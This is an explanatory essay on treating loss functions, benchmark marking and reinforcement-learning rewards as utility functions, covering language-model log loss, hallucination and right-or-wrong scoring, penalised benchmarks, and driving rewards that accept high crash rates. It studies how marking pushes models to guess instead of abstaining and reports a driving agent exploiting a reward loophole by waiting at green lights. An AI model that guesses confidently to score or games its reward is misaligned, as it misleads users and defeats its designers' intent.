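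Critics of squared error object that many of these hospitals could not exist, because no doctor would wait for a probability of 95% before ordering a biopsy. Some medical statisticians prefer *net benefit*, which counts hits and subtracts false alarms, with the weight of each false alarm set by a single threshold. At a threshold of 1%, each false alarm subtracts 1/99 of a hit, so classifier A in the table has a net benefit of 28 − 300/99, or about 25.0 hits per 1,000 patients, and B has about 23.6. Net benefit always ranks classifiers in the same order as expected cost, but someone has to choose the threshold. Flores and colleagues propose a compromise that averages the cost only over thresholds doctors consider plausible, say from 5% to 20%. Flores, Smith and colleagues do something similar for clinics that are unsure what share of their patients will be sick.

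When we average over several cost ratios, the result depends on how we scale the costs. In prostate cancer screening, which Flores and colleagues use as an example, a miss can lead to death and a false alarm to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, and men differ over how to weigh the two. Each man's threshold depends only on the ratio of his two costs, so it is the same whether we write them as 1 and 99 or as 10 and 990. But in the average, a man whose costs we write ten times larger counts ten times as much. Squared error makes each man's two costs add up to 1, and log loss scales them differently. Expected utility theory gives no reason to prefer either scaling, because it offers no way to compare one man's utilities with another's.

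## A language model scored on its next word and on test questions

A *language model*, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a classifier with many classes. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every *token* (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next. Developers first train the model to predict the tokens of a huge collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*, in which the standard objective is log loss. They then adjust it to follow instructions and answer questions, and mostly compare it with other models by the share of test questions it gets right. Both scores are averages of a number assigned to each outcome, but the numbers they assign to a mistake are very different.

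### The next token as a gamble

If the training text has N tokens, the pretraining objective is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to token i on the basis of the tokens before it. In the terms of decision theory, the act is the whole probability distribution that the model outputs, the state is the token that actually comes next, and the utility is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives 60% to "Canberra" and 30% to "Sydney". The utility is ln 0.6 = −0.51 if the next word is "Canberra" and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it is "Sydney". The state is what somebody wrote, which may be false. If the writer made the common mistake, a model that gave more probability to "Sydney" gets the better score.

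The formal reading therefore holds, and the utility function is an old one. It is the logarithm that Bernoulli proposed for the coin game, and *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) describes the log score as the utility of a bettor who values wealth in this way. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You Are Looking Through* (2013) sets out a suitable game. A gambler divides all his money among tickets on every possible outcome. Each £1 ticket on the outcome that occurs pays £b, and the others pay nothing. If he put a share p(x) of his money on what happened, his wealth is multiplied by b · p(x), so its logarithm changes by

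ln b + ln p(x).

The first term does not depend on how he bets, so the bets that maximise his expected log wealth are also the forecast that maximises expected log score.

Suppose three tokens could come next, with true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a winning ticket pays £3.

| Shares of money on the three tokens | Wealth afterwards, per £1 | Average wealth | Average log wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
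| 50%, 30%, 20% | £1.50, £0.90 or £0.60 | £1.14 | 0.069 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | £2.40, £0.30 or £0.30 | £1.35 | −0.164 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | £3, £0 or £0 | £1.50 | −∞ |

A gambler who wants the highest average wealth from a single round puts everything on the most likely token. A gambler with logarithmic utility bets in proportion to the true probabilities. The formula in *KellyBench* (2026) shows that this remains his best strategy when the tickets pay different amounts, because the payouts only add a term that his bets cannot change. The second gambler's average log wealth is 0.233 lower than the first's, and his expected log loss is higher by the same amount. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) states this equality for events with two outcomes.

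The logarithm need not express anyone's attitude to risk, however. John Kelly, who analysed this kind of betting in 1956, justified it by the results over many rounds. When a gambler stakes all his money each time, each round multiplies his wealth by some factor, and *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) quotes Kelly's explanation that "it is the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets". After 100 rounds of the game above, the first gambler will typically have about 1,000 times his original money, while the third will almost certainly have lost everything in the first few rounds. The log losses on a document also add up, and their sum is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the whole document. This corresponds to a gambler who carries his winnings from each token to the next.

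Professional bettors do not always follow the formula either. According to *KellyBench*, Bill Benter, who built a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, staked only a fraction of what Kelly's rule recommends because his probability estimates might be wrong.

The −∞ in the table is a problem for the theory because an outcome with a utility of −∞ violates continuity: no prize could make up for even the smallest chance of it. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) defends the −∞ as sometimes accurate, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome goes bankrupt and can't keep betting. Language models avoid the problem in practice because their last calculation gives every token a probability above zero.

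### A wrong dose and a wrong comma

Suppose a leaflet reads "take 5 mg", and the model gives 50% to "5". Its loss on that token is 0.69 whether it gave the other 50% to "6" or to "50", even though a 50 mg dose could kill someone. Log loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) calls this property locality and notes that the log score is essentially the only proper rule that has it. A different scoring rule wouldn't help much. Squared error takes into account how the model spread the rest of its probability, but not what the other tokens mean.

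If the model gives 50% to a comma later in the leaflet, and the comma is there, the loss is again 0.69. Every token has a weight of 1/N, so a dose and a comma contribute differently to the total loss only if the model gives them different probabilities. Like the spam filter's log loss, this loss does not represent what anyone wants, but a model needs to learn what text is like before anyone can adjust it to give safe advice about medicines.

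The makeup of the training text determines the remaining weights. If 2% of the tokens come from medical texts and 20% from online forums, the forums count for ten times as much, and one long document can count for more than several short ones. Whoever decides which texts to collect, filter out or repeat therefore also sets these weights.

These weights change the best prediction only if they depend on which token comes next. If developers multiplied the loss by ten on every token that follows "the recommended dose is", the true probabilities would still be the best prediction there, because the weight is the same whichever number comes next. A weight attached to particular next tokens, such as dangerously high doses, would distort the probabilities, as the weight on pneumonia did for the X-ray classifier. But no real model predicts every text perfectly, so even a weight that leaves the best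 prediction unchanged affects where the model makes its errors.

### Why good prediction still produces false statements

A model can have a low log loss and still produce many plausible falsehoods, which researchers call *hallucinations*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this with the example of birthdays. Suppose the training text never mentions a person's date of birth. After the words "was born on", the best a model can do is give each date a probability of about 1/365. If it produces text by drawing from these probabilities, the date will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

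Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once matters because Alan Turing showed that it can be used to estimate how much of the subject is missing from the text. The proof assumes that the model is roughly calibrated. Minimising log loss encourages calibration, because if raising or lowering a whole group of probabilities would reduce the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum.

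A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, but its log loss would be very high, because people rarely write "I don't know". Developers can teach a model to abstain after pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests discourages them from doing so.

### Guessing under right-or-wrong marking

Most tests for language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model's best answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected score is

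p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

if it answers and 0 if it says "I don't know". Answering is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever p is above zero. If a model doesn't know 10,000 people's birthdays and guesses every one, it can expect about 27 points and 9,973 false statements. By abstaining it would get no points and make no false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove the general version, that abstaining is never the best response under such marking, whatever the test taker believes about the answers.

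Giving zero to both a false answer and an honest "I don't know" is a value judgement. This marking can represent someone's preferences only if they are indifferent between the two, however serious the question. Someone playing a quiz with no penalty for errors may be indifferent, but a nurse asking about a dose would hardly be.

Kalai and colleagues examined how ten widely used benchmarks, or standard tests, score the answer "I don't know". Nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give "I don't know" no credit. One of these is SWE-bench, in which a model must repair software and gets credit only if the program then passes its tests. The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and Kalai and colleagues suspect that "I don't know" could score lower there than a passable answer containing falsehoods.

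OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanies the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, an ideal model would give as many right answers and as few wrong ones as possible. Combining these aims into a single score requires choosing how many right answers make up for one wrong answer. The last three columns below give the points per 100 questions with a penalty of 0, 1 or 3 points for each wrong answer.

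| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Cost 0 | Cost 1 | Cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

The older o4-mini ranks first when wrong answers carry no penalty, but a penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the order. Someone who prefers o4-mini on these figures must think that one right answer makes up for about 25 wrong ones. At a penalty of 1 point, both models score lower than a model that always abstains. OpenAI concludes from the comparison that strategic guessing improves accuracy, but the figures are weak evidence for this because the two models differ in much more than their willingness to guess.

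### A penalty that matches a stated confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should come with a confidence threshold t. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p > t. This works like the treatment threshold for the X-ray classifier, with "I don't know" as the certain option. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their own formula gives 3). An answer that the model holds with 80% confidence is worth 0.8 − 0.2 · 3 = 0.2 points, and one that it holds with 70% confidence is worth 0.7 − 0.3 · 3 = −0.2. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9. At t = 0 it disappears, which leaves ordinary right-or-wrong marking.

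Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and multiplying by 4 gives 1, 0 and −3, the same marks as before. Since a utility scale has no fixed zero or unit, the two schemes represent the same preferences.

Some exams for people have long penalised wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT and India's entrance exam for engineering colleges. AI researchers have used such penalties too, but Kalai and colleagues want them in the main benchmarks, rather than in extra tests of hallucination that few developers will care about. They also want each question to state the confidence threshold, t. Without a stated threshold, a cautious model does best under a high penalty and a bold one under a low penalty, so the ranking depends on a number missing from the question.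 If the question states the threshold, one model can do well at every level by answering whenever its confidence is above t.

Testing at many thresholds would also bring the marking close to log loss. Suppose an examiner asks the same question at every threshold between 0 and 1, and a model with confidence p answers whenever the threshold is below p. Its average score is p if the answer is right and p + ln(1 − p) if it is wrong. Like log loss, this score is strictly proper. A wrong answer loses about 0.5 points at 70% confidence and 3.6 at 99%, and the penalty grows without limit as confidence approaches certainty.

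### Who chooses the threshold

Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harms, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They would accept a somewhat arbitrary or even random threshold t. Since t would not then measure how harmful an error is, the preference reading fails for their proposal too. Their choice is still reasonable, because a random threshold can show whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A hospital or a law firm would have to choose its own threshold before using the model.

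The scheme also gives every wrong answer to a question the same penalty. A birthday that is one day out is penalised as much as one that is six months out, and a slightly wrong dose as much as a lethal one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and call their three categories a "false trichotomy", though they think three are better than two.

A well-chosen threshold is of little use if the model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Suppose its answers are right 60% of the time when it is 90% confident. At t = 0.75, it will give these answers and lose an average of 0.6 points on each. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

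### Whether marking causes hallucination

The proof about guessing describes the best way to take a test, but it doesn't show that this is why models guess. A benchmark can affect a model only through the model's developers, who may train it on similar questions or choose the version with the highest score. OpenAI's post says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but that most of them encourage guessing. The company's table suggests that developers can resist this pressure, since gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions at a time when nearly all the main benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining.

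False statements have explanations other than test scoring. The birthday argument predicts them even before anyone grades the model on a test. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can learn to sound sure even if no benchmark rewards it.

The best evidence that marking affects how a model behaves comes from changing the marks during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained several models with a reward for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models, and changing the size of the reward shifted the balance between accuracy and errors. The experiment does not show how much public leaderboards influence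 what developers train on.

### Benchmarks that take points off

Some newer benchmarks do penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced one with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Their score is

100 · (right − wrong) / (all questions),

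so a wrong answer cancels a right one, while abstentions and partly right answers count as zero. The implied threshold is 50%. As *Beyond Confidence* (2026) quotes the instructions, they tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but they don't mention the size of the penalty. A model that took this as a reason to answer only when it was 75% sure would lose points by its caution, since an answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.2 points on average.

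When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained from every question would have ranked fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although it answered only 36% of questions correctly. GPT-5 on its "high" setting answered 39% correctly but gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, which works out to a score of about −10.

Scores have risen quickly since then. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33, while GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy (57%) but came third with 20. By September, GPT-6 Astra led with 44. It would be a mistake to look at errors alone, because a model that never answers would have a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right, of zero. In the same September listing, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%.

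In October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from *AA-Omniscience*, so scores on the new version, v1.1, are not comparable with earlier ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, 68%, so its score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable would rank above Carbon. Carbon moves ahead once the penalty exceeds about half a point, and with a penalty of 3 points the scores would be roughly 45 for Carbon and 2 for Fable. Neither model took the test with a 3-point penalty, and both might have abstained more if they had.

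A prominent ranking of language models also includes a test that penalises wrong answers. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis' main index added this test, AA-Omniscience, and dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the right-or-wrong tests in the survey by Kalai and colleagues.

A stricter rule can still give no reward for abstaining. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. But the lowest possible score is zero, the same as for submitting nothing, so a model with low confidence in its memo loses no marks by submitting it.

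## Driving rewards and the crash risk they accept

Engineers can train driving software by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody. The software typically earns points for progress towards its destination and loses points for a crash. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) treated the return, here the total points for a whole trip, as a utility function and calculated how much crash risk it would justify.

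### From a crash penalty to a crash rate

Suppose an engineer gives a car 10 points for reaching its destination, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash. The order is sensible, and −100 looks severe. If the car arrives safely with probability p and otherwise crashes, its expected return is

10p − 100(1 − p),

which is above zero when p > 100/110, or about 91%. Driving therefore ranks above staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 11. If trips are 10 km long, that is about one crash every 110 km (105 km if the crash happens halfway). Hardly anyone would get into such a car.

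The 91% is an indifference point, which the continuity axiom guarantees for any three outcomes ranked from best to worst. Once a safe trip is worth 10 and staying parked is worth 0, a crash reward of −100 has a definite meaning, even if the engineer only meant "very bad". In this example, the penalty in points is almost the same as the tolerable number of kilometres per crash, so an engineer who would tolerate one crash every 75,000 km would have to write roughly −75,000.

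### What nine reward functions implied

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and examined ten of them closely. They had to write to researchers for missing details, because only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount, time steps and rules for ending a run. In another of the ten, the simulated car could not crash, which left nine reward functions to test.

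Knox and colleagues first compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. They presumed that any appropriate group of people would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher return. One of the seven was for a racing video game, which they say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards.

The table gives their estimated returns for five of the nine. CARLA is a widely used driving simulator, and the first row is the reward function its developers published with it.

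| Reward function | Arrives safely | Stays parked | Crashes halfway | Km per crash at the indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 1,003 | 0 | 501 | none, as the crash beats parking |
| CIRL, city driving (2018) | 36,000 | 0 | 16,900 | none, as the crash beats parking |
| Chen's roundabout (2019) | 1,225 | −50 | 601.5 | none, as the crash beats parking |
| LeTS-Drive, driving in a crowd (2019) | −31 | −120 | −2,342 | 1.02 |
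| Isele's intersection (2018) | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.11 |

(For the LeTS-Drive crash, the study's appendix prints −515.71, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, and only this value leads to the published 1.02 km.)

The first three fail because they reward progress far more than they penalise crashes. The CARLA reward gives 1 point for every metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for total collision damage. CIRL deducts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, but the car gains that many in less than 0.2 seconds of driving at 60 km/h. No crash rate is too high under these rewards, because even a trip that is certain to end in a crash halfway scores higher than not driving.

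The last two rewards rank the three trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues could calculate an indifference point for each. The intersection reward ranks driving above waiting as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six. For LeTS-Drive, the limit is about one trip in 26, and each trip is only 40 metres long.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the distance between police-reported collisions for US drivers aged 50 to 60, the safest age group, and for those aged 16 to 17, the least safe. They also made a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds, whose risk they put at 37 times that of other drivers their age. This implies about 2,000 km between collisions for a drunk teenager and 75,000 km for a sober one. The law forbids drunk driving but lets sober teenagers drive, so the two teenage figures give very rough bounds on the risk that Americans accept. All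 nine reward functions rank a car that crashes as often as the drunk teenager above a parked one, and the strictest, LeTS-Drive, does so even for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often.

These estimates depend on assumptions, especially about how a parked car is scored. LeTS-Drive gives no points for arriving and deducts one point per second, so driving is worthwhile only because a parked car keeps losing points until a 120-second time limit. With a 60-second limit, the figure would be about 3.2 km per crash. If refusing the trip lost no points, it would score higher than even a safe arrival. The per-kilometre comparison is also unfavourable to a study that covers only a difficult turn, since the human figures include many easy kilometres, though no sober driver would accept one crash in six turns.

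Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, although nearly all the studies used it in training. Discounting would make a distant crash matter even less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a crash 30 seconds ahead counts for about 5% of its full penalty.

The figures show which crash rates would still make driving better than parking if the return were someone's utility, not how often the trained cars crashed. The formal reading holds for all nine reward functions, but the preference reading fails because it is hard to think of a passenger, pedestrian or regulator who would accept these trade-offs.

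### Rewards adjusted until the car learned

The way researchers chose the numbers explains this. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained a car with it, watched how it drove, and changed the weights or terms until the car drove satisfactorily. This process never requires anyone to ask how many crashes are acceptable. If a car does not move, lowering the crash penalty is an easy way to get it going, and the final penalty depends on how badly the car drove early in training.

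Thirteen of the 19 publications also rewarded or penalised behaviour itself, such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or changing lanes. Engineers use the term *reward shaping* for adding rewards that guide the learner towards behaviour that usually leads to good results. Knox and colleagues contrast this with the advice in Russell and Norvig's textbook to measure what one wants to achieve rather than how one thinks the agent should behave. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

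The study proposes eight "sanity checks", including the comparison of trips and the indifference points. Two others test for reward shaping that isn't guaranteed to be harmless and for loopholes that a car can learn to exploit. The remaining four are warning signs rather than proof of a fault: the reward omits an important outcome, it counts an outcome twice, it was designed by trial and error, or its published description is incomplete.

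A reward that represented a considered attitude to risk would need numbers from elsewhere. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation values small reductions in the risk of death at $11.6 million per life (its 2020 figure). If a safe trip is worth $10 and the only other outcome is a fatal crash, the indifference point is one death in about 1.16 million trips. This leaves open whose valuations to use, since a taxi company, its passengers and the people who live along the road could all value the same trip differently.

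### Reward as a training signal

Engineers can object that they never meant the reward as a utility. They use it to train the car, and judge the finished car by other measures, such as how often it reaches its destination. The X-ray classifier example partly supports this objection, because a loss that ignored the hospital's values could produce the better system there too.

A severe penalty can also stop a car from learning. Under the reward of 10, 0 and −100, a beginner that crashes on half its trips averages −45 points per trip, so it does better by staying parked. But then it never gets the practice that would make driving worthwhile. *DriveMind* (2025) reports a comparison in which large safety penalties often made a car overly conservative. It also reports that earlier methods with only negative rewards produced cars that barely moved. This second finding is weaker evidence, because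 a reward with nothing for progress and a penalty for crashing makes parking the best policy even for a perfect driver.

Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward describes the task and shouldn't change with the skill of the learner. They suggest starting with a car that already drives reasonably well, or keeping temporary aids to learning separate from the true reward. There is one kind of shaping that provably does no harm to the objective. In *potential-based shaping*, the engineer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward at each step:

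new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the best policy unchanged.

An example without discounting shows why. Suppose the engineer adds 1 point per kilometre to the reward of 10, 0 and −100 to encourage progress. On a 10 km route, a safe trip now scores 20 and a crash halfway scores −95. The indifference point falls from 91% to 95/115, or 83%, so a car maximising expected reward would now accept a crash risk of up to about 17%. With potential-based shaping, the potential is 1 point for each kilometre driven so far, and it returns to zero when the trip ends. The car gains 10 extra points on a safe trip and loses them on arrival, or gains 5 before a crash halfway and loses them in the crash. The totals are again 10, 0 and −100, but the car still gets feedback at every kilometre.

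With discounting, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove a stronger result than the one from 1999. For runs without a fixed end, the shaping terms cancel except for the potential of the starting situation, so

new expected return = old expected return − average Φ(start).

If all trips begin from the same situation, or the same distribution of situations, every lottery over trips loses the same amount, so the lotteries' ranking and the indifference points don't change. If two lotteries have different starting distributions, some choice of potential can reverse their order.

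The defence can therefore be tested by checking whether the extra rewards are potential-based. If they are, an engineer can use them as a training signal without changing how the objective ranks any gamble. But none of the eight closely examined publications that used shaping explicitly separated it from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee. If a car earns a bonus for staying in its lane and still has that bonus at the end of the trip, the bonus is part of the objective, even if the engineer meant it only as a training signal.

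Potential-based shaping also can't solve the beginner's problem by itself. Since it preserves the ranking, a beginner that crashes on half its trips still has an expected return 45 points lower than a parked car's. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The early rewards are then used only for training, and the final reward can represent the risk that people accept.

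A driving policy outputs steering and braking, with the trade-off between speed and safety already built in. A hospital can decide how heavily to weigh each kind of error after the X-ray classifier has been trained, but someone who wants a more cautious car usually has to retrain the policy or put a separate safety system around it.

### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

Knox and colleagues examined rewards from before 2021, and some researchers have since taken up their criticisms. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that most designers still added up separate terms for safety, progress and comfort. The eight sanity checks were the only method they found for validating a reward function, and they considered some of the checks impractical to do by hand. They recommended *rulebooks*, which rank rules by priority instead of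 weighting them.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest change in design, citing the Knox study and rejecting sums of shaped rewards. It reports a loophole in Roach, a popular earlier system that rewarded the car for driving at a target speed. Since the target speed at a red light is zero, the car sometimes learned to wait at a green light until it turned red, then collect easy rewards for standing still.

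Their own reward mostly gives the car points for the share of the route it completes, up to 100 for the whole route. Speeding and similar faults reduce the points for progress, and a collision ends the run and subtracts 1 point. On the CARLA benchmark, their car hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach's, and its overall driving score was 64 against 22. They also used far more training data, which the simpler reward made possible. When they used larger batches of data for each training update, the driving score fell from 34 to 2 with Roach's reward but rose from 21 to 38 with theirs.

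However, the new reward fails the same test as the old ones when read as a utility function. A car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, and a parked car scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that it would not discourage the car from starting to drive early in training. A crash loses points mainly by ending the route, so a crash near the start loses almost 101 points and a crash with 5% of the route left loses only 6, even though the later crash could hurt a pedestrian just as badly.

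Counting progress this way also implies an odd preference about ordinary trips. Being dropped off halfway for certain scores 50 points, the same as the expected score from an even chance of a complete trip or no trip. Knox and colleagues had already objected to such a measure because they would much prefer a taxi service that cancels half its trips to one that always stops halfway.

CARLA's benchmark, the driving score, multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for infractions. Like the reward, it can therefore rank a car that crashes halfway along the route above one that stays parked, so judging cars by the benchmark instead of the reward doesn't avoid this problem. nuPlan, the other simulator that Jaeger and colleagues used, sets the score to zero after a collision, so a crash can at best tie with staying parked.

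Other recent designs vary the penalty with the kind of crash. *How to Brake?* (2025) makes it proportional to the relative speed of the vehicles, so a gentle bump is penalised less than a violent collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same penalty as for driving off the road. On the arrival and collision points alone, with 0 for staying parked, driving has the higher expected reward until the car hits another vehicle on five trips in seven, or a pedestrian or cyclist on five trips in eight. This isn't the whole trade-off, because the reward also has terms for speed, progress and smoothness, and designers can set safety limits as constraints outside a reward.

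Some designers try to keep safety from being traded against other aims. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a large crash penalty for this purpose. But with any finite penalty, a small enough chance of a crash is still worth taking if arriving is rewarded. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in 3.2-second stretches and sets the return for a stretch to −5 if the car crashes, whatever progress it made in that stretch. Points from earlier stretches remain, so a long drive that ends in a crash can still score higher than staying parked.

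Rewards for behaviour are still common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists many, including a small bonus for each moment without a collision, which a parked car would also receive. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) penalises a car for entering risky areas, to guide it before any collision happens. *How to Brake?* describes some of its terms as shaping to make learning easier, but they are ordinary penalties rather than changes in a potential, and it adds them to the same total as the crash penalty.

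*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) follows an earlier system, Gigaflow, in making the crash penalty adjustable. The car earns 0.25 points per waypoint and loses C · (1 + 0.1v) points if it hits another vehicle at v metres per second. Sisask et al. draw C at random between 0 and 1 for each simulated car and give it to the driving network as an input, so one network learns to drive at many levels of caution. They do this to fill the simulator with varied traffic, not to find the right level of caution for a real car. Even at C = 1, the maximum, a car that crashes at 10 metres per second loses only 2 points, so it still scores higher than a parked car if it passes more than eight waypoints first.

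To address the preference reading, Muslimani and colleagues score how well a reward function agrees with a person's ranking of trips and gambles. In their driving example, a safe trip is worth 10 points, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above the parked car, but most people would probably prefer the parked car. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six possible comparisons, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67, on a scale from −1 to 1.

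In a test of the score, 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the score and 93% with it. The agents looked for food and water in a small grid world, and the "expert" ranking used to calculate the score came from the task's own performance measure rather than from a person.

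## When a sum of rewards can stand for what a designer wants

Most of the driving rewards failed because their designers never asked how much crash risk was acceptable. Better reward values would have helped, but some goals can't be represented by any reward values. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies which goals a reward can represent. One of its examples is a self-driving taxi that carries passengers between an airport and a university and has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use.

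If Sutton's reward hypothesis is true, some reward for each step of the taxi's work captures whatever balance the designer has in mind, and the taxi only has to maximise the expected sum. Bowling and colleagues find the conditions that the designer's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than confirming or refuting it.

### What the four axioms give

In this set-up, a *history* is a sequence of steps, each consisting of what the taxi observes and what it then does. The designer ranks lotteries over histories, and ranks policies by the lotteries they produce. If the taxi runs indefinitely, she prefers one policy to another when it gives the better lottery over histories of every length beyond some point. If her ranking satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every whole history h has a utility u(h).

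These utilities can be turned into rewards by making the reward for each step the change in utility when that step is added to the history so far. Suppose a day without near misses has utility 0, a day with one has −1, and a day with two has −11, because one near miss may be bad luck but two suggest a fault. The reward is then −1 for the first near miss and −10 for the second, so calculating it requires a record of what happened earlier that day. Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step and therefore gives both near misses the same number.

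### The fifth axiom

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom they call *temporal γ-indifference*. It requires that placing the same step t in front of any two lotteries multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

The designer can express this condition through choices between gambles, without mentioning utility. For all lotteries A and B and every step t, she must be indifferent between the two sides of

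1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · A,

where the fractions are probabilities.

Suppose t is a charging stop, A is a trip with a passenger who has a flight to catch, B is an empty trip back, and γ(t) = 1, so all the probabilities are one half. In the gamble on the left, the taxi either charges and then takes the passenger, or makes the empty trip without charging. In the gamble on the right, it either charges and then makes the empty trip, or takes the passenger without charging. Both gambles give an even chance of each trip and an even chance of a charging stop, and differ only in which trip the stop delays. A designer who minds the stop more when it delays the passenger is not indifferent between the gambles, so she violates the axiom for this γ.

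The formula for the return follows in a few lines. Lotteries between which the designer is indifferent have equal expected utility, so after multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) we have

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A).

Now let A be a single history h and let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, and write r(t) for the utility of step t on its own. Then

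u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Applying this repeatedly gives the discounted return r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so a Markov reward and a discount of this form can represent a designer's ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies all five axioms.

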